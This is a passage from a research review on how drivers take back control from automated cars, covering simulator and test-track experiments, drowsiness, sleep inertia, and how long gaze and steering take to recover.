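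The longer takeover times may partly reflect drivers who see the hazard but wait to respond until it becomes urgent. Louw and colleagues suggest that, after automation, drivers respond to an obstacle's growing image much as they do in manual driving. If steering or braking also switches the automation off, researchers will record this wait as a long takeover time, even though the driver may have been ready much earlier.

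In the experiments for which Liang and colleagues could calculate this, the recommended time budgets left drivers an average of 6 seconds after a takeover that took 2.65 seconds. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) found that safety and comfort in the Delft simulator were best when drivers had a similar margin, about 5 to 6 seconds, left after taking over. They propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a margin of roughly this length.

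The figure is a reasonable starting point for design, but the experiment does not show that a longer warning would produce the same benefit. All the drivers had a budget of 7 seconds, so those with 5 or 6 seconds left were the ones who had taken over within 1 or 2 seconds. They may have been more alert or skilful, or faced easier traffic, so a slow driver who got a longer warning might not do as well.

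The reviews also cannot show whether the aftereffect is physical or mental, because more time to take over should help whether drivers need it to find the wheel or to work out what the traffic is doing.

### Other differences between the experiments

Simulator and test-track studies differ in many ways besides the timing of the takeover request. But within each study, the baseline drivers used the same simulator or car as the drivers who had just taken over, and usually drove at the same speed. So a difference between the settings can make the aftereffect larger only if it hampers drivers who have just taken over more than it hampers baseline drivers.

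Pipkorn suggests that missing motion and force feedback may have inflated the accelerations in simulators. Drivers who have just taken hold of the wheel are not yet used to how the simulator responds, unlike drivers who have been steering it for ten minutes. The available comparison gives this explanation little support, because the increase was larger in Gold's moving simulator than in the fixed desktop simulator used in 2015. However, the two studies used different scenarios and measures, so this is weak evidence either way.

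**Risk.** Because a simulator is safe, a driver playing a game might finish a move before looking up. A baseline driver has nothing to finish, so lower perceived risk could lengthen the delay after automation in particular. It explains harsh braking less convincingly, since people who feel safe have less reason to brake hard.

**Speed.** Higher speeds in simulators could make a small loss of control look large. Many simulator studies used about 120 km/h, compared with 50 to 70 km/h on the Volvo track. The same turn of the wheel produces about three times as much sideways acceleration at 120 km/h as at 70 km/h, so a clumsy movement has a larger effect. Stopping from 120 km/h also takes 1.7 times as much deceleration as stopping from 70 km/h in the same time. Higher speed does not by itself require sharper steering, because the sideways acceleration needed for a lane change depends on the time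 available, not the speed.

**Time budget.** Drivers on the Volvo track also had more total time than drivers in simulators, and the experiments cannot separate the effect of this extra time from that of the order in which the request and the hazard appeared. But the balloon-car drivers had only about 3 seconds left once the car ahead moved, less than in most simulator studies. When they were ready, they did not need long to steer around the balloon car. The extra time let them prepare and, in the early-request group, gave them a chance to see the obstacle in advance.

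Practice may have hidden an aftereffect in the roadworks experiment, but not in the balloon-car experiment, where each driver met the obstacle only once. Practice does seem to matter a great deal in critical situations. All 16 collisions in the 2017 Leeds experiment happened in the first critical event and none in the second.

Drivers switch off Volvo's system by holding down two buttons, which is slower than using the wheel or the brake. With an obstacle already in view, that delay should have made the track results worse, not better.

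Of these, the shorter time budget seems to matter most, largely because it gives drivers less time to prepare. Motion, risk and speed could each contribute to an aftereffect, but nobody has measured how much.

### The same takeover in a simulator and a real car

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) makes the closest comparison of the two settings. Twenty-six people drove in a simulator that did not move, and 12 others used a Tesla's Autopilot on English motorways. In both settings, a recorded voice asked drivers to resume control about a dozen times in 20 minutes. There was no hazard, and the researchers told them to take over only when they felt it was safe.

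The median takeover time was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road. Pipkorn and colleagues cite this as a sign that simulators may exaggerate the effects of automation. If drivers do need 1.5 seconds longer in a simulator, they spend more of their available time preparing to take over, so the effects of the simulator and the timing of the request could compound each other.

But the simulator may not have caused the difference. Its drivers had to press a touchscreen button, whereas the Tesla drivers could use a stalk, the brake or the steering wheel. Unlike the simulator drivers, the Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training and used driver assistance before. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but think the setting accounts for most of the gap because earlier studies of other in-car tasks found gaps of similar size.

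They also conclude that the simulator has strong "relative validity", meaning it gets the direction and relative size of effects right even if the absolute times are wrong. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times in the two settings. To calculate it, they sorted each set of times from shortest to longest and correlated the two lists. Any two sorted lists are likely to correlate strongly, because both rise from beginning to end. The result shows that the times had a similar spread, with a few very slow drivers in each setting, but not that whatever slows drivers in a simulator also slows them on the road.

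A better check would be whether a difference between two tasks has the same direction in both settings. The study has data for one such comparison. In the simulator, drivers took longer to resume control (4.56 seconds) than to hand it over (4.20 seconds). On the road, they were slightly faster to resume control (3.08 seconds) than to hand it over (3.18 seconds). The difference on the road is too small to mean much, but it does not support the claim of relative validity.

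Other comparisons of takeover times give conflicting results. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in carmakers' own vehicles, far below the 2.72 seconds in Zhang's meta-analysis, which covers mostly simulator studies. But those drivers were probably trained testers watching for faults. In the roadworks experiment, ordinary Volvo employees playing a game took 3.22 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues note that Zhang's results would predict about 3.20 seconds for a time budget of 10 seconds, and McDonald's about 3.75. Simulators may therefore measure average takeover times fairly accurately, at least for some ways of switching off the automation.

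None of this measures an aftereffect, because measuring one requires a hazard and a baseline. When Pipkorn and colleagues published the roadworks experiment, they knew of no study that had directly compared aftereffects between test environments.

### An experiment to separate timing from the test environment

Pipkorn and colleagues propose running the same protocol in a simulator and on a test track. They also propose giving drivers enough time to prepare before they see the hazard. Researchers could do both in one experiment with six groups. In each setting, one group would drive manually, one would get the takeover request as the obstacle appeared, and one would get it 10 seconds earlier.

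Everyone would drive at 70 km/h behind another car, which would move aside to reveal the obstacle 7 seconds ahead. Nobody should be able to glimpse it sooner, which many drivers did in the balloon-car experiment. The drivers using automation would all do the same task on a tablet and switch the automation off in the same way. Each person would meet the obstacle only once, because drivers learn so much from a first encounter. Researchers would also have to assign people at random to the simulator or a real car, to avoid the difference in experience between Eriksson's two groups.

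The competing explanations lead to different results:

| Main cause of the aftereffect | Request as the obstacle appears | Request 10 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | Worse than manual, by a similar amount in both settings | Same as manual in both settings |
| The simulator | Much worse than manual in the simulator, slightly worse in the car | Still worse than manual in the simulator, but not in the car |
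| A lasting mental effect | Worse than manual in both settings | Still worse than manual in both settings |

A mental effect that fades within 10 seconds would look the same as preparation time. To tell them apart, researchers could add a group that looks at a screen during automation but keeps both hands on the wheel and a foot by the brake. These drivers would have little physical preparation left, so if they still responded late when the request and obstacle came at the same time, most of the delay would have to come from looking up and understanding the road.

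The manual group would need to meet the obstacle from the same distance as the others, which is hard to arrange when drivers choose their own speed and gap. *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles* gives guidance on keeping the situation constant for manual drivers. Adaptive cruise control would be an easier solution, but it might slow drivers' reactions.

Researchers can show drivers an obstacle and a request to take over at the same moment in a real car. In *The real T(h)OR* (2019), a robot drove a car on a test track while participants did another task, until a request interrupted them and they had to avoid a real obstacle. Wintersberger and colleagues also used a test track for urgent requests, to check findings from simulators. In the proposed experiment, the car should brake automatically at the last moment if the driver has not acted, and researchers should count that as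 a crash.

The groups would have to be larger than in the Volvo experiments. In the balloon-car experiment, the late-request group's extra sideways acceleration was about 0.8 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 25 people in each. To detect whether the aftereffect is that much larger in a simulator than in a car, the experiment would need about 50 per group, or 300 people in all. If the true difference is half as large, it would need four times as many.

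## Whether a longer automated drive makes recovery worse

Drivers in the Volvo experiments took over after 4.5 to 30 minutes of automated driving, but a motorway journey can last for hours. Experiments that compare shorter and longer drives have found little change within the first 20 minutes. After 45 minutes to an hour, drivers take over half a second to a little over a second later on average. Some also avoid the hazard less smoothly, and a few don't respond at all.

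The length of the drive probably matters less than the driver's state at the end of it. Some people are drowsy after 15 minutes, while others are still alert after an hour. Most of these experiments also compare long automated drives only with short ones, so they don't show whether recovery is worse after a long automated drive than after an equally long manual one.

### Short and long drives compared

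Pipkorn and colleagues compare their roadworks experiment with three simulator studies. In one, by Feldhütter and colleagues (2017), drivers took only 0.1 seconds longer to take over after 20 minutes of automated driving than after 5, and their accelerations and time to collision did not change significantly.

The other two used longer drives and found clearer effects. In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues (2019) tested 30 people in a moving simulator while they watched a film of their choice. Everyone had 10 minutes of automation, then an hour, then another 10 minutes, with a takeover after each period. After the hour, drivers were drowsier, reacted later and swerved more sharply. Practice cannot explain this decline, because they had already done one takeover by then, which should have helped them.

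Jarosch and Bengler (2018), in *Is It the Duration of the Ride or the Non-driving Related Task*, compared takeovers from two BMW simulator studies that differed only in the length of the automated drive. Trained raters scored videos of the takeovers. The length of the drive seemed to matter more than what drivers had been doing during it, although individuals varied widely. Comparing two separate studies gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning drivers to a short or long drive.

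*Getting back in the loop* (Portron, Perrotte and colleagues, 2024) covered the widest range of drive lengths. The researchers split 51 students into four groups, which watched a film during 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes of automated driving in a fixed simulator. The car then signalled them to take over just as the vehicle ahead braked hard. Automatic emergency braking was switched off, so a driver who did nothing would crash. After a 10-minute break, everyone repeated the same drive.

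| Experiment | Automated drive | Time budget | Setting | Result after the longer drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldhütter and colleagues | 5 or 20 min | 6 s | Simulator | Takeover 0.1 s later, driving unchanged |
| Roadworks experiment, Pipkorn and colleagues | 4.5 or 14 min | 9–11 s | Test track | Takeover 0.5 s later, no clear change in driving |
| Jarosch and Bengler | 25 or 50 min | 7 s | Simulator | Worse takeovers |
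| Bourrelly and colleagues | 10 or 60 min | 10 s | Simulator | Takeover 0.5 s later, sharper swerves |
| Portron and colleagues | 5, 15, 45 or 60 min | 8.3 s | Simulator | Takeover 1 s later beyond 30 min (first drive only), crashes uneven |

A threshold somewhere between 25 and 45 minutes would fit all five results. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that the time budgets do not explain the pattern, because the studies that found larger effects did not consistently give drivers less time. The experiments also differed in what drivers did during automation, what hazard they met and how researchers judged the takeover, and any of these differences could have contributed.

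However, a gradual decline fits the takeover times at least as well as a threshold. In Bourrelly's experiment, takeovers were 0.5 seconds slower after 50 additional minutes of automated driving, or 0.01 seconds per additional minute. At that rate, the 15 additional minutes in Feldhütter's experiment would add 0.15 seconds, which is close to what Feldhütter measured and hard to detect in a small study.

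In the first drive of Portron's experiment, the four groups' average takeover times were 3.21, 3.47, 4.07 and 4.51 seconds, in order from the shortest drive to the longest. Portron and colleagues reject a linear relationship, partly because the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.097). But their test does not take the order of the groups into account. A straight line fitted to the published averages rises by about 0.023 seconds per minute of driving and comes within 0.1 seconds of every group's average, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). The increase in the second drive was smaller and could be due to chance.

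Portron and colleagues doubt that recovery gets steadily worse as the automated drive gets longer, mainly because of the crashes. Over both drives, four people crashed in the 5-minute group, none in the 15-minute group, seven in the 45-minute group and three in the 60-minute group. The researchers suggest that limiting automated driving to between 15 and 30 minutes might be sensible, but warn that other factors may explain the differences.

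An uneven pattern is unsurprising with only 12 or 13 people in each group. The difference between the two shortest drives could well be chance (p ≈ 0.10, Fisher's exact test), and there is no obvious reason why 5 minutes would be more dangerous than 15. When the groups are combined, four of the 26 people with short drives crashed, compared with 10 of the 25 with long ones (p ≈ 0.06). This suggests that crashes are more common after long drives, but the evidence is not strong.

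### Forgetting, fatigue and sleepiness

A longer drive gives people more time to forget how to switch the automation off. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that forgetting, or immersion in the game, may explain why four drivers in the roadworks experiment fumbled with the buttons after the longer drive. Regular use should largely prevent such forgetting. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the slower responses in Portron's experiment, where drivers only had to press a pedal.

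Passive fatigue is tiredness from having too little to do for too long, while active fatigue comes from sustained effort. *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, by Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues, describes active fatigue as the most frequent kind in manual driving. Sleepiness is the urge to fall asleep, and it depends heavily on the previous night's sleep and the time of day. Researchers do not agree on exactly where fatigue ends and sleepiness begins. The distinction is still useful in practice, because an interesting task can relieve passive fatigue but cannot replace lost sleep.

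UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, came close to separating the two in a 2016 simulator experiment with 60 people aged 18 to 87, described in *Tiredness and level 3*. Half had slept normally and drove during the day. The other half had slept for less than five hours on average and drove in the evening, in simulated night-time. In each half, 15 people used automation and 15 drove by hand, and nobody had another task to do during the drive.

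The rested drivers received a takeover request, or a warning if they were driving by hand, after about an hour. Drivers who were short of sleep received it once they looked moderately tired, such as by closing their eyes for about a second at a time. It had begun to rain heavily, and about 5 seconds later the car ahead braked from 120 to 80 km/h.

*Asleep at the automated wheel*, a 2019 journal paper on the same experiment, reports that about 30% of the drivers who were short of sleep were slower to switch off the automation. Drivers took an average of 3.2 seconds after a short night and 2.4 seconds after a long drive, and their times varied more than twice as much after a short night. Lack of sleep therefore seems to have made some drivers much slower without slowing everyone. If a car allowed only enough time for the average tired driver, these slower drivers would not have enough.

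Nine out of ten moderately tired drivers had switched the automation off within 6 to 7 seconds, according to UDV. They needed 12 to 15 seconds to look at a mirror and the speedometer, up to 6 seconds longer than drivers who had been driving by hand. The tired drivers, who had been given nothing to do, took about as long as alert drivers in the insurers' earlier experiment who had been strongly distracted by a game during a short automated drive.

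Half the participants drove manually, so this experiment also tests whether automation causes the tiredness. According to a summary by Portron and colleagues, signs of fatigue appeared sooner in automated driving than in manual driving under the same conditions. Automation therefore probably causes some of the harm seen after a long automated drive, although an hour of manual driving tires people too.

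Giving drivers something to do has its own risk. Portron and colleagues checked the videos of the drivers who crashed and found only two who were extremely drowsy, one of them after just 5 minutes of automation. The others were too absorbed in the film to notice the request and react to it. Portron and colleagues suspect that the scene in the film mattered, since the 15-minute group was watching a fight both times and nobody in it crashed. But the 45-minute group was also watching a fight on its second drive, and four of its 13 members crashed.

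### Long drives in real cars

Simulators are dull, so they might make people drowsy faster than real cars do. Two experiments on public roads suggest that this is not a serious problem.

In *Effects of non-driving related tasks in prolonged conditional automated driving*, Jarosch, Paradies and colleagues drove 42 people through real traffic in a Wizard-of-Oz car. Some had to do a monotonous monitoring task, while the others could do what they liked. The monitoring group rated themselves as sleepier and had their eyes closed for more of the time. Fatigue developed within an hour, about as fast as in a simulator.

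In *Highly automated driving*, Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues tried to make people drowsy on a German motorway. They put 31 Audi employees in the left-hand seat of a right-hand-drive car, with a dummy steering wheel and pedals, while someone behind a curtain drove. Participants had avoided caffeine for five hours, had no phone and listened to relaxing music. Two researchers in the back watched their faces on a screen and rated their drowsiness.

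| Minutes of automated driving | At least drowsy | Extremely drowsy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 0% |
| 20 | 23% | 3% |
| 30 | 47% | 17% |
| 45 | 60% | 40% |
| 60 | 73% | 57% |

The figures are the share of 30 people who had reached each level at least once. "Drowsy" meant closing the eyes for one to two seconds at a time, and "extremely drowsy" meant closing them for four seconds or more, or falling asleep. The share of extremely drowsy people grew rapidly between 20 and 60 minutes, which could explain why experiments with drives of 20 minutes or less find so little. There seems to be no single threshold, since people reached this state at very different times and more than a third never did. Drivers with a phone and coffee would probably stay alert for longer.

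Even so, extreme drowsiness did not slow people's first reactions. Nine people received a takeover request when alert, again when drowsy and then when extremely drowsy. They put their hands on the wheel after 1.74, 1.49 and 1.49 seconds on average. Practice could have hidden some slowing, because the drowsiest takeover always came last. Weinbeer and colleagues looked for a practice effect using a second group, whose first takeover on the motorway came when they were already drowsy, and found no sign of one. But the groups they compared had only 10 and 12 people, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

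The experiment also had an easy takeover. When brake lights appeared on small dashboard displays, participants had to turn the dummy wheel left as if changing lanes. Weinbeer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how well anyone would have driven. They cite a simulator study in which drowsiness did not delay drivers' responses but affected their sideways acceleration.

The balloon-car experiment is still the best evidence on whether drivers can avoid a hazard in a real car after a fairly long automated drive, but it did not compare drives of different lengths and was not designed to test drowsy people.

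### Waking up to take over

A driver who has fallen asleep also faces sleep inertia, the grogginess and slow thinking that follow waking. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues studied it in 24 people who had slept about four hours the night before (*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, 2025). On three evenings, participants lay back in a simulator and could sleep for 20, 40 or 60 minutes. The car then raised the seat and gave them up to 30 seconds to take over on an empty road. For comparison, they also took over after 5 minutes of listening to a podcast.

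In an earlier analysis of the same drives, the researchers found that nap length made little difference to how people drove afterwards. How deeply they were sleeping just before the request mattered more. Sleep without vivid dreaming has three stages, from N1, the lightest, to N3, the deepest. Drivers made more errors after waking from N2 or N3 than when they had already been awake. But takeover times increased most clearly after N1, and the trend after the deeper stages was not statistically significant. This is hard to explain if deeper sleep simply makes people slower. The researchers could not choose which stage people woke from, so other differences between the drivers may have affected the comparison.

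In the 2025 analysis, drivers who had just woken from N2 or N3 had more of the slow brain waves typical of sleep, but also more of the fast waves associated with alertness, and their hearts were beating faster. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that the stress of having to drive immediately may have caused this mixture. If they are right, a car that treats a fast heartbeat as a sign of alertness could hand control to someone who is still half asleep.

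Sleep inertia can last up to 30 minutes, according to *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, a simulator study by Tomzig and colleagues. The 31 drivers in the study kept their lane and speed less well after sleeping. They also chose to drive more slowly, which may have compensated for some of the impairment. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. Tomzig and colleagues describe a 2011 Air Canada flight on which a first officer resumed work less than a minute after waking. Seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed, and investigators identified sleep inertia as the main cause.

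A request 9 or 18 seconds before a hazard, as in the balloon-car experiment, comes far too late for sleep inertia to wear off. A car that lets its driver sleep would have to wake them many minutes in advance or deal with the hazard itself. A Level 3 car should instead detect drowsiness and act before the driver falls asleep.

### Using automation again and again

Practice seems to help drivers decide what to do after a takeover. In the second drive of Portron's experiment, people braked more gently (average peak deceleration fell from 7.6 to 5.4 m/s²), completed the lane change sooner, and behaved more alike. Since the hazard was the same in both drives, some of this improvement may not carry over to a different hazard.

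Six people crashed in the first drive and eight in the second. None of the first six crashed again, but this would happen by chance about one time in three. Judging from the videos, most of these drivers seem to have crashed because they did not notice the request, which would explain why knowing how to avoid the obstacle did not help them. Portron and colleagues conclude that drivers may need systematic training, because repetition alone did not help everyone.

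Bourrelly and colleagues suggest splitting a long automated drive into several short periods. This could keep drivers more alert and give them regular practice. But it would remove much of the benefit of automation, and each additional handover could go wrong.

All these experiments lasted one session or a few, so they provide little evidence about weeks or months of use. Drivers would become familiar with the buttons and the warning sound, which should make takeovers faster. They might also come to trust the car more and prepare less carefully after a request, especially if hundreds of earlier requests had led to nothing dangerous. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) argue that most takeover experiments bear little resemblance to real automated driving. That criticism applies particularly here, because participants expect several takeovers in an afternoon, while an owner may go months without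 an urgent one.

The loss of driving skill that Bainbridge's argument predicts would take longer still to appear, and should depend on how much people still drive by hand. Someone who uses automation only in motorway traffic jams would still steer and brake every day, but might get little practice at changing lanes quickly at high speed. A new driver who used automation from the start might never learn to do this well.

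Researchers could measure such a loss by testing owners with an unexpected obstacle before they get an automated car and again a year later, alongside similar people who continue to drive by hand. Both groups should also face the obstacle after a period of manual driving. If the owners did worse even after driving manually, they would have lost skill. If they did worse only right after automated driving, the more likely causes would be fatigue, distraction or too much trust in the car.

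## How long drivers take to watch the road and steer normally again

Most studies time drivers only until they switch the automation off. By then, a driver may have looked at little besides a phone and a dashboard message. In a study on public roads in Gothenburg, every driver switched the automation off within 10 seconds of the takeover request, but drivers needed about 15 seconds to look at the road as much as they did in manual driving.

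In real cars, steering seems to return to normal sooner than that, although one simulator experiment found that it took up to 40 seconds. A driver who can steer well again may therefore still overlook a hazard that has not come into view. In another simulator experiment, drivers needed at least 8 seconds' warning to anticipate such hazards as well as people who had been driving all along did. Test-track experiments have put an obstacle in front of drivers in the first seconds after they took back control, but apparently none has used a hazard that drivers had to look for.

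### Four takeover requests on a ring road

Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, filmed 30 Volvo employees on a Gothenburg ring road with speed limits of 70 and 80 km/h. They rode in a Wizard-of-Oz car that was driven for them for four to six minutes at a time, while they could use a phone or read. Each person received four takeover requests in about an hour, none followed by a staged hazard. As a baseline, they also drove the same road manually, alone in the car.

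In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues used the same drives to study the order in which people prepared to take over. After 72% of the requests, the driver looked first at the instrument panel. Drivers looking at a phone or something similar when the request came were generally slower at every step than those looking at the road. Where they were looking made more difference than how many requests they had already answered.

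In about 5% of cases, the driver switched the automation off without having looked ahead. (The thesis gives this as a share of participants, but 5% of the 30 participants would be 1.5 people, so it is more likely a share of the requests.) Pipkorn considers this a safety concern, because these drivers had become responsible for driving without checking the road. Pipkorn suggests that a camera-based monitoring system could stop drivers from switching the automation off until they have looked ahead. That seems sensible for a routine handover, but carmakers would need to make sure that a camera error could not prevent a driver from taking control immediately when needed.

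### Measuring where drivers look

To measure attention, the researchers took video from 30 seconds before each request to 30 seconds after it. They reviewed the 112 usable clips by hand at ten frames per second, about 67,000 frames in all, and noted whether the driver was looking at the road ahead, a mirror, the instrument panel, the centre screen, a handheld item or something else. They then calculated "percent road centre", the percentage of frames in which the driver looked at the road ahead, leaving out frames where they couldn't tell where the driver was looking.

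| Period | Share of gaze on the road ahead |
|---|---|
| Last 30 seconds of automated driving | 41% |
| At the moment of the request | 37% |
| 1 second after the request | 8% |
| First 6 seconds after the request | 34% |
| 15 to 30 seconds after the request | 71% |
| Manual baseline | 71–75% |

The request was meant to make drivers watch the road, but at first it led many to look away. The fall from 37% to 8% means at least three-quarters of the drivers who had been watching the road were looking elsewhere a second after the request.

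The 15-second figure is approximate because Pipkorn and colleagues picked it by looking at a plot of the data. They then compared the next 15 seconds with manual driving, and the medians were almost identical, at 71.3% and 71.4%. They report no significant difference (p = 0.79), but the test statistic printed beside it, z = −2.67, would give p ≈ 0.008. A misplaced decimal point is the most likely explanation, given how close the medians are.

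Percent road centre also counts a look in the mirror as a look away from the road. Drivers who have just taken over should check their mirrors, so some of the shortfall may reflect useful checks. Drivers can also look at the road without taking in what is there, as some of those who crashed in assisted driving may have done. The measure is therefore better evidence that a driver could not have seen something ahead than that they did see it.

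During automation, drivers varied widely in how much they watched the road. Some hardly looked away, while one looked away for about five minutes, nearly a whole automated drive. Overall, 38% of glances away from the road lasted more than 2 seconds. In manual driving, only 2% did, and the longest lasted 3.6 seconds. The hidden driver may have encouraged participants to look away, because they could see that person's head and shoulders and the researchers had told them that he or she would step in if the automation failed.

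### How the display drew drivers' eyes

The design of the request probably caused much of the initial drop. The car sounded a tone and showed the message "Autopilot ending" on the instrument panel, with a red bar that shrank over the 6 seconds drivers had to respond. While they held down the two buttons, two turquoise bars moved towards each other and met when the automation was off. Drivers had to look down at the panel to see how much time they had left or whether they had held the buttons long enough. After 75% of the requests, they looked at it at least twice in the first 6 seconds.

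Pipkorn and colleagues suggest showing the message on a head-up display, which projects it onto the driver's view of the road. They warn that drivers might still concentrate on the message and miss the traffic beyond it. If the request were spoken, drivers wouldn't have to read anything. The experiment tested only one design, so it cannot show how much faster drivers would look back at the road with another.

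The display is unlikely to explain the whole 15 seconds. Drivers typically switched the automation off after 3 or 4 seconds, and the panel then returned to its normal view. They still looked at the road less than usual for about 10 more seconds. Some of their glances away from the road during that time may have been ordinary speedometer checks, since drivers also looked at the instrument panel more than anything except the road when driving manually.

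An hour of practice made no clear difference. In the first 6 seconds after each of the four requests, drivers spent a median of 35% to 37% of the time looking at the road. After weeks of use, drivers might recognise the tone and stop reading the message. They might also watch the road less during automation. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2021 simulator study by Metz and colleagues in which people watched the road less over six sessions on different days, as their trust in the system grew.

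### Slow drivers and average times

Pipkorn combines the response times from the public road and the two test-track experiments with takeover requests:

| Action after the request | Average time | Slowest driver |
|---|---|---|
| First glance at the instrument panel | 0.7 s | 6–7 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.2–2.2 s | 8.7 s |
| Automation off | 2.9–4.1 s | 11.6 s |

At 70 km/h, a car travels 56 metres in 2.9 seconds and 226 metres in 11.6 seconds. The slowest time probably belongs to one of the three people in the balloon-car experiment who took 10 seconds or more. Both groups' averages in that experiment were above the range in the thesis, so the thesis's figures here may be medians, which a few very slow drivers raise less than the mean.

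An average can obscure how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. If nine people switch the automation off after 3 seconds and one does so after 11.6, the mean is just under 4 seconds. If the car allowed 5 seconds, one driver in ten would still not have switched the automation off in time.

The same driver can also be quick on one occasion and slow on another. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, argue that carmakers and policymakers need to allow for differences within drivers as well as between them. If one response in a thousand were too slow, a driver who answered two takeover requests a day would run out of time about once every 16 months. The three Volvo experiments together recorded fewer than 200 takeovers, far too few to show how slow the slowest response in a thousand would be, and some drivers almost certainly take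 longer than 11.6 seconds.

### Steering and speed after a takeover

*Post-takeover stabilisation* is the period in which a driver deals with whatever led to the takeover request and readjusts to manual driving. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* separates it from the takeover itself, and cites a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. Researchers usually judge stabilisation by how steadily the driver steers, holds the lane and controls speed.

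The longest estimate comes from *Transition to manual: Driver behaviour when resuming control from a highly automated vehicle* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), which analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway in Leeds. In one drive, the automation switched off for a minute after every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. The researchers divided the first minute of manual driving into 5-second slots and compared them.

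Drivers made few steering corrections in the first 10 seconds, and the car hardly moved within its lane. Both the corrections and the sideways movement then increased sharply and did not settle until 35 to 40 seconds after the handover. Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers took about 10 seconds to resume control properly. If so, the car was steadiest before the driver had properly resumed control, presumably because it was already going in the right direction. A steady lane position in the first few seconds is therefore poor evidence of good control.

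Drivers also looked at the road more consistently after the scheduled handovers than after those triggered by looking away, when their gaze stayed unsettled for up to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues suggest that drivers regain control better when they expect the automation to switch off. But the drivers who triggered a handover by looking away had, by design, just spent 10 seconds doing so, so distraction could explain the difference as well as surprise could.

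The experiment also lacked a manual baseline, because the drive that Merat and colleagues call the baseline was almost entirely automated. Their result shows when driving stopped changing, but the drivers may have been driving normally before then, or may still not have been driving normally after 40 seconds.

Experiments in real traffic found milder effects. In *Noncritical State Transitions During Conditionally Automated Driving on German Freeways*, Naujoks, Purucker and colleagues (2019) tested 34 people in a Wizard-of-Oz car around Stuttgart after about 5 or 15 minutes of automation. People took longer to take over when they had been holding something or had turned away from the road, and lane position varied more just after the handover. The drivers still mostly rated the situations as "harmless".

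Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023), in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, tested 20 people in rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. They describe the aftereffects on manual driving as "close to negligible". According to Pipkorn, these drivers had not experienced or been trained in takeovers before, which probably explains why they took much longer to take over than the Volvo drivers. They became faster with experience.

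Pipkorn concludes from these two studies that drivers soon steer and keep their lane as well as they do in manual driving. That is a fair conclusion for routine handovers, when drivers can wait for a convenient moment and do not need to manoeuvre sharply. Congested traffic is also an easy test of steering, because a small error at low speed moves the car sideways only slowly. The 35 to 40 seconds in the Leeds simulator may be due to the higher speed, the simulator itself or a stricter definition of settled driving, and the available experiments cannot separate these explanations.

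### Why steering may recover before looking

In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues use a 1985 model by Michon that divides driving into three levels. The control level covers steering within the lane and holding a speed, which experienced drivers do almost without thinking. The tactical level covers deciding whether to overtake or slow down, and the strategic level covers choosing a route.

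Drivers get immediate feedback on their steering. They see the car drift towards the lane marking, correct it, and regain a feel for the wheel within a few corrections. But a driver who fails to check a side road gets no feedback unless a car pulls out of it. Drivers also have to search for hazards in several places and remember what they saw, which takes longer than following a lane.

Pampel and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Damböck and colleagues in which 4 seconds' notice was generally enough for drivers to control the car adequately. When a lane was closed ahead, however, drivers changed lanes in better time with 8 seconds' notice than with 4. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on the UK government's website, similarly notes that drivers regain basic perception of the road quickly but need longer for more complex activities. Response times in the studies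 it covers ranged from 3 to 20 seconds.

Pampel and colleagues gave 16 people in a simulator either 5 or 50 seconds' notice before they had to take over driving. Participants could not take over sooner, so everyone given the same notice had the same time to prepare, unlike in most experiments. After the longer notice, they controlled their speed better over the next minute and seemed to have a better grasp of the situation. They also did better on these measures when they had not been playing a tablet game during automation. But in the first 10 seconds, they kept their lane less well when they had not been playing. This is the opposite of what we would expect if distraction were the main cause of poor steering, though with only 16 participants the result may be due to chance.

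The evidence that steering recovers before gaze is still indirect. The Gothenburg experiment measured gaze but did not examine steering in detail, and the evidence that steering recovers quickly in real cars comes mainly from the Stuttgart and San Francisco studies. Merat and colleagues measured both in the same drivers and found that steering and gaze took about equally long to stabilize after handovers triggered by looking away. An experiment on a public road that recorded both, with a manual baseline for each, could fairly easily show which recovers first.

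### Hazards that have not yet appeared

Researchers use latent hazards, places where something dangerous could emerge but has not yet, to test whether drivers anticipate danger. For example, a van parked beside a pedestrian crossing could be hiding someone about to step out. An alert driver glances at the edge of the van before reaching it. Researchers record eye movements to tell whether a driver looked there in time.

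*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel et al., 2016) compared people who drove a simulator by hand throughout with people who took over from automation. Those taking over first spent more than a minute on a task inside the car. They were told not to look up until a tone signalled them to take over, 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. Manual drivers detected nearly 40% more hazards than drivers with 4 seconds' notice. Drivers taking over needed at least 8 seconds' notice to anticipate hazards as well as the manual drivers did.

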